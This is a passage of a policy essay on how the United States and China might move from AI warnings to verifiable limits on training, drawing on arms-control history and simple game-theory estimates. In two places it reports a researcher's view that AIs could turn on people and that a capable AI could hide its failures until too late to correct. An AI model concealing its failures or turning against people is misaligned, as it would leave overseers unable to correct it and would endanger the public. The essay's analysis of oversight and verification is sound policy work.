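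A scare can explain why governments begin, but not why they would still be tightening the rules three years later, when people are no longer frightened. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) suggests that the two countries could make later steps less dependent on fear by agreeing on warning signs and enforceable brakes. They might decide now, for example, that both will pause if a model can do most of an AI company's research.

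They would still have to agree that the sign had appeared, which would be hard if outsiders saw as little of the evidence as they did in METR's work at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues worry that by the time everyone accepts that AI has reached a milestone, companies may have passed a more dangerous one.

### What would move two rivals to the next stage

Arms control and the debate about AI suggest six conditions for moving from one stage to the next: a shared fear, instruments that work, a tolerable loss of secrets, no expectation of a lasting lead, support at home, and a credible response to cheating. Two rivals could exchange warnings with only a shared fear, but they would probably need most of the other conditions before they limited training.

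Shared fear has the best historical support, since it led the United States and the Soviet Union to draft the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' September meeting. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

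However, the two countries have to fear the same thing. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If so, Beijing may worry less than Washington about runaway systems, though it would also give up less by accepting a limit on them. Fear of a rival could hinder verification, because a government that expected an attack might well hide its data centres instead of declaring them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that other states might take extreme preventive action against the United States if they saw its AI as a severe enough threat. They suggest that the United States could reduce this danger by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states.

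Working verification instruments matter most once an agreement limits something, though the joint nuclear experiments of 1988 suggest that they remove objections to a deal but don't make countries want one. Harack and colleagues expect that research done now will make later agreements more likely by reducing their cost and the security worries they raise. But Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that a deal doesn't have to wait for futuristic technology, because the United States and China could simply give auditors comprehensive access to the main AI companies.

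This would need little new equipment, but it would expose more secrets, which Coe and Vaynman argue is why arms control is rare. Plan A avoids the problem by having companies publish their algorithms, so that inspectors have less to steal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this would attract China to a deal by giving it American methods and time to catch up. Those are the terms Washington would be least willing to accept. Beijing, however, would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment, even if each side could verify the other's compliance.

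Friedman's objection is strongest when the leader expects its lead to last. An article in War on the Rocks argues that rivals may want to warn each other about their progress if neither thinks a small, temporary lead will become a long monopoly. Otherwise, the country that is behind would welcome the warnings, but the leader would have no reason to give them.

The United States could require a much higher risk of catastrophe than China before it preferred a deal to racing. Take the invented numbers from the Chinese side of the bargain, where coming first was worth 100, permanent second place 10 and a deal that kept the countries level 35. If China has a 30% chance of coming first, the United States has 70%, and racing is worth 73 to it. Suppose that a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. China would prefer the level deal once it thought the race carried a risk of about 5%, but the United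 States would hold out until the risk reached 52%. If safer development made both countries so much richer that the level deal was worth 60, the American threshold would fall to about 18%.

Much then depends on what American leaders believe about the danger. Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. A president who agreed would sign on these numbers, but one who put the risk at 10% would not. The size of the lead matters too. Lifland and colleagues put it at about four to eight months in raw capabilities, which sounds temporary. But Anthropic argued in 2026 that stricter export controls and a crackdown on copying could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic said such a lead would also help efforts to talk to Chinese experts about safety, but Chinese officials could just as easily read it as proof that Washington wanted to win before negotiating.

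Americans seem ready to support slower AI development. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, which josefely cites, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities in both parties. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* describes a possible slowdown in which public distrust grows, probably over jobs, and politicians respond even if few voters worry about extinction. Such voters might be content with domestic rules, though, and have no opinion on whether Chinese inspectors should enter American data centres. In China, the leadership's support matters more than the public's, and regulators already have experience with AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, over four years they built the world's most extensive AI rules without dramatically slowing innovation.

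Finally, each side has to believe that the other would respond if it cheated. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* argues that the weakest part of the AI Futures Project's scenario is human conduct, not technology. An instrument can show that a data centre used more power than declared, but people still have to decide what that means and whether to act.

Scher and colleagues would let states respond to violations with sanctions, then with sabotage of computers and, as a last resort, with military strikes. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A site with 10,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in three days, before the explanation was due. A state could also ask for an inspection within 24 hours, but the treaty's Executive Council would have to agree unanimously. Its first members would be the United States and China, so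 either could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

### How agreements have broken down

Five reversals since the 1990s suggest which of these conditions matter most. Cheating played a part in only some of them.

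The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a vast weapons programme while a member. In 1986 members agreed to exchange information each year, but the exchange was voluntary in practice and many never took part. In 1995 they began negotiating a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and that visits would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

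Both objections had some force, because a small laboratory can make a dangerous germ, and it looks much like a laboratory that makes vaccines. The protocol would have provided too little evidence of compliance to justify the secrets it exposed. A declaration rule for AI could fail in the same way if dangerous training came to need only a few hundred chips. One powerful state's opposition was also enough to block a detailed text that had taken years to negotiate, and the convention still has no inspectors.

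The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, had some of the most intrusive inspections ever agreed to. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied it and made accusations of its own.

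By then neither side had the right to inspect the other. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's launch canister, but American officials replied that looking at a canister does not show how far a missile can fly. The United States left the treaty that August over the charge, which nobody could settle. China, which had never joined, had built a large force of such missiles, and this gave the United States another reason to leave. Scher and colleagues note that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits either.

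In 1992, inspectors in North Korea found that their samples did not match the government's account of how much plutonium it had separated. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked to see two more sites, supporting its request with American satellite photographs. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It reversed that decision one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, and in a 1994 deal with the United States it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors.

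The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Sanctions followed but did not stop its weapons program. Better detection would have made little difference, because other governments had no response that was both effective and acceptable to them.

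Iran's case is almost the opposite. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and admitted more inspectors in exchange for sanctions relief. The inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the main limits. The United States left anyway in May 2018, under a new president who objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and cut back the inspectors' access in 2021. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

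The deal failed even though verification had worked. The US Senate had never approved it as a treaty, so a later president could undo it. The understandings that Trump and Xi reached in 2026 have the same weakness.

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume them in 2022, Russia refused. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, and the two countries also stopped exchanging data. Both governments said they would stay within the treaty's warhead limits, which remained in place until it expired in February 2026.

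The checks therefore disappeared before the limits did. If an AI agreement broke down in the same order, the two rivals could spend several years under a training limit that neither could verify. Each would worry that the other was hiding a training run, even though neither had formally broken the agreement.

To make leaving harder, Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. North Korea's conduct suggests that a government determined to race would not spend a year giving up its clusters first. They also mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each side permanently shut down the other's clusters. The switches would work without the departing state's help, but a government that feared a surprise attack would be unlikely to agree to install one.

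### Small steps or a full plan kept ready

Small steps are a low-risk way to test a rival's good faith, and they may also help keep AI under human control. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that modest results, such as a common way to define urgent safety concerns, might make that control possible despite the race.

Progress has been slow, though. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024 and took 28 months to agree to set up an incident channel. If the next three steps (advance notice of training runs, exchanged declarations and visits to data centres) took 28 months each, the governments would reach the last one in September 2033. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*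 that most institutions, including governments, already cannot keep up with AI.

Experts disagree about what the current talks should lead to, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* contrasts two views. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. The analyst Paul Triolo expects the dialogue to produce a way of managing crises, not arms control. A crisis channel is quicker to set up, but it could work well for ten years without bringing a limit on training any closer.

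A weak early regime can also mislead. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is running a secret project. It makes a visit that would expose such a project only one time in five, and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a secret project is still about 26%. A check that would expose the project nine times in ten would reduce it to about 4%. If politicians announced both results as "no violations found", they would be reassuring people without good reason after the weaker check. The inspections in Iraq before 1991 gave this kind of false comfort.

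One remedy is to publish the chance of detection with the result. A government that says its visit had only a 20% chance of finding a secret project will get less credit for the visit, but it won't weaken the case for a better check.

The alternative to gradual growth is to prepare a complete regime and wait for a chance to adopt it. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan then shapes what follows. Scher and colleagues likewise think it is essential to have measures ready to adopt quickly once world leaders decide to act.

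The nuclear test ban of 1963 is an example of a crisis speeding up an agreement that was already partly prepared. American, British and Soviet negotiators had discussed a ban since 1958 without success. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and the following July the negotiators finished a treaty in Moscow in ten days. They could work so fast because the arguments were familiar and much of the text already existed. But the crisis only made it possible to adopt a ban that the two sides could already check from a distance. A treaty that also banned underground tests took another 33 years.

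AI has already had one warning shot, the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. It seems to have sped up measures that people had already prepared, such as outside evaluations, but it did not lead to any limit on training.

Preparing for a crisis has its own problems. Kokotajlo warns that a capable AI could hide its failures until it was too late to correct them, leaving no useful warning. An accident might also turn the two rivals against each other, for instance if each blamed the other's hackers. And officials who had never seen the instruments would have to decide within days whether to trust them. Small steps taken beforehand help, because people who have already exchanged declarations or run a joint trial know whom to call and what the readings look like. IFP also values such preparation because it gives governments an option they could use later without committing them now.

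There is also some disagreement about what to prepare. *The scramble* argues that advanced hardware and cryptographic proofs can mostly wait until an interim deal is in force, when governments will pay far more for them and AI may help to design them. It adds that officials wouldn't trust them before then. This is a good argument for starting with simple things, such as lists of chips, agreed inspection procedures and vetted auditors. It is less convincing for equipment that engineers must attack and repair many times before a rival will trust it, because more money can speed up that work only to a limited extent.

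Lifland and colleagues would make an exception for equipment that restricts existing chips to running finished models. They think that without it, an agreement made in a hurry might require each country to shut down most of its chips for a time. Assuming for illustration that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the two countries would lose $480 million a day by switching off ten million of them. Companies would press for an exemption almost immediately, and the deal might not last long enough for anyone to build a better check. Kokotajlo's team puts the initial cost of the verification hardware for Plan A at less than $10 billion, about what the countries would lose in three weeks of such a shutdown.
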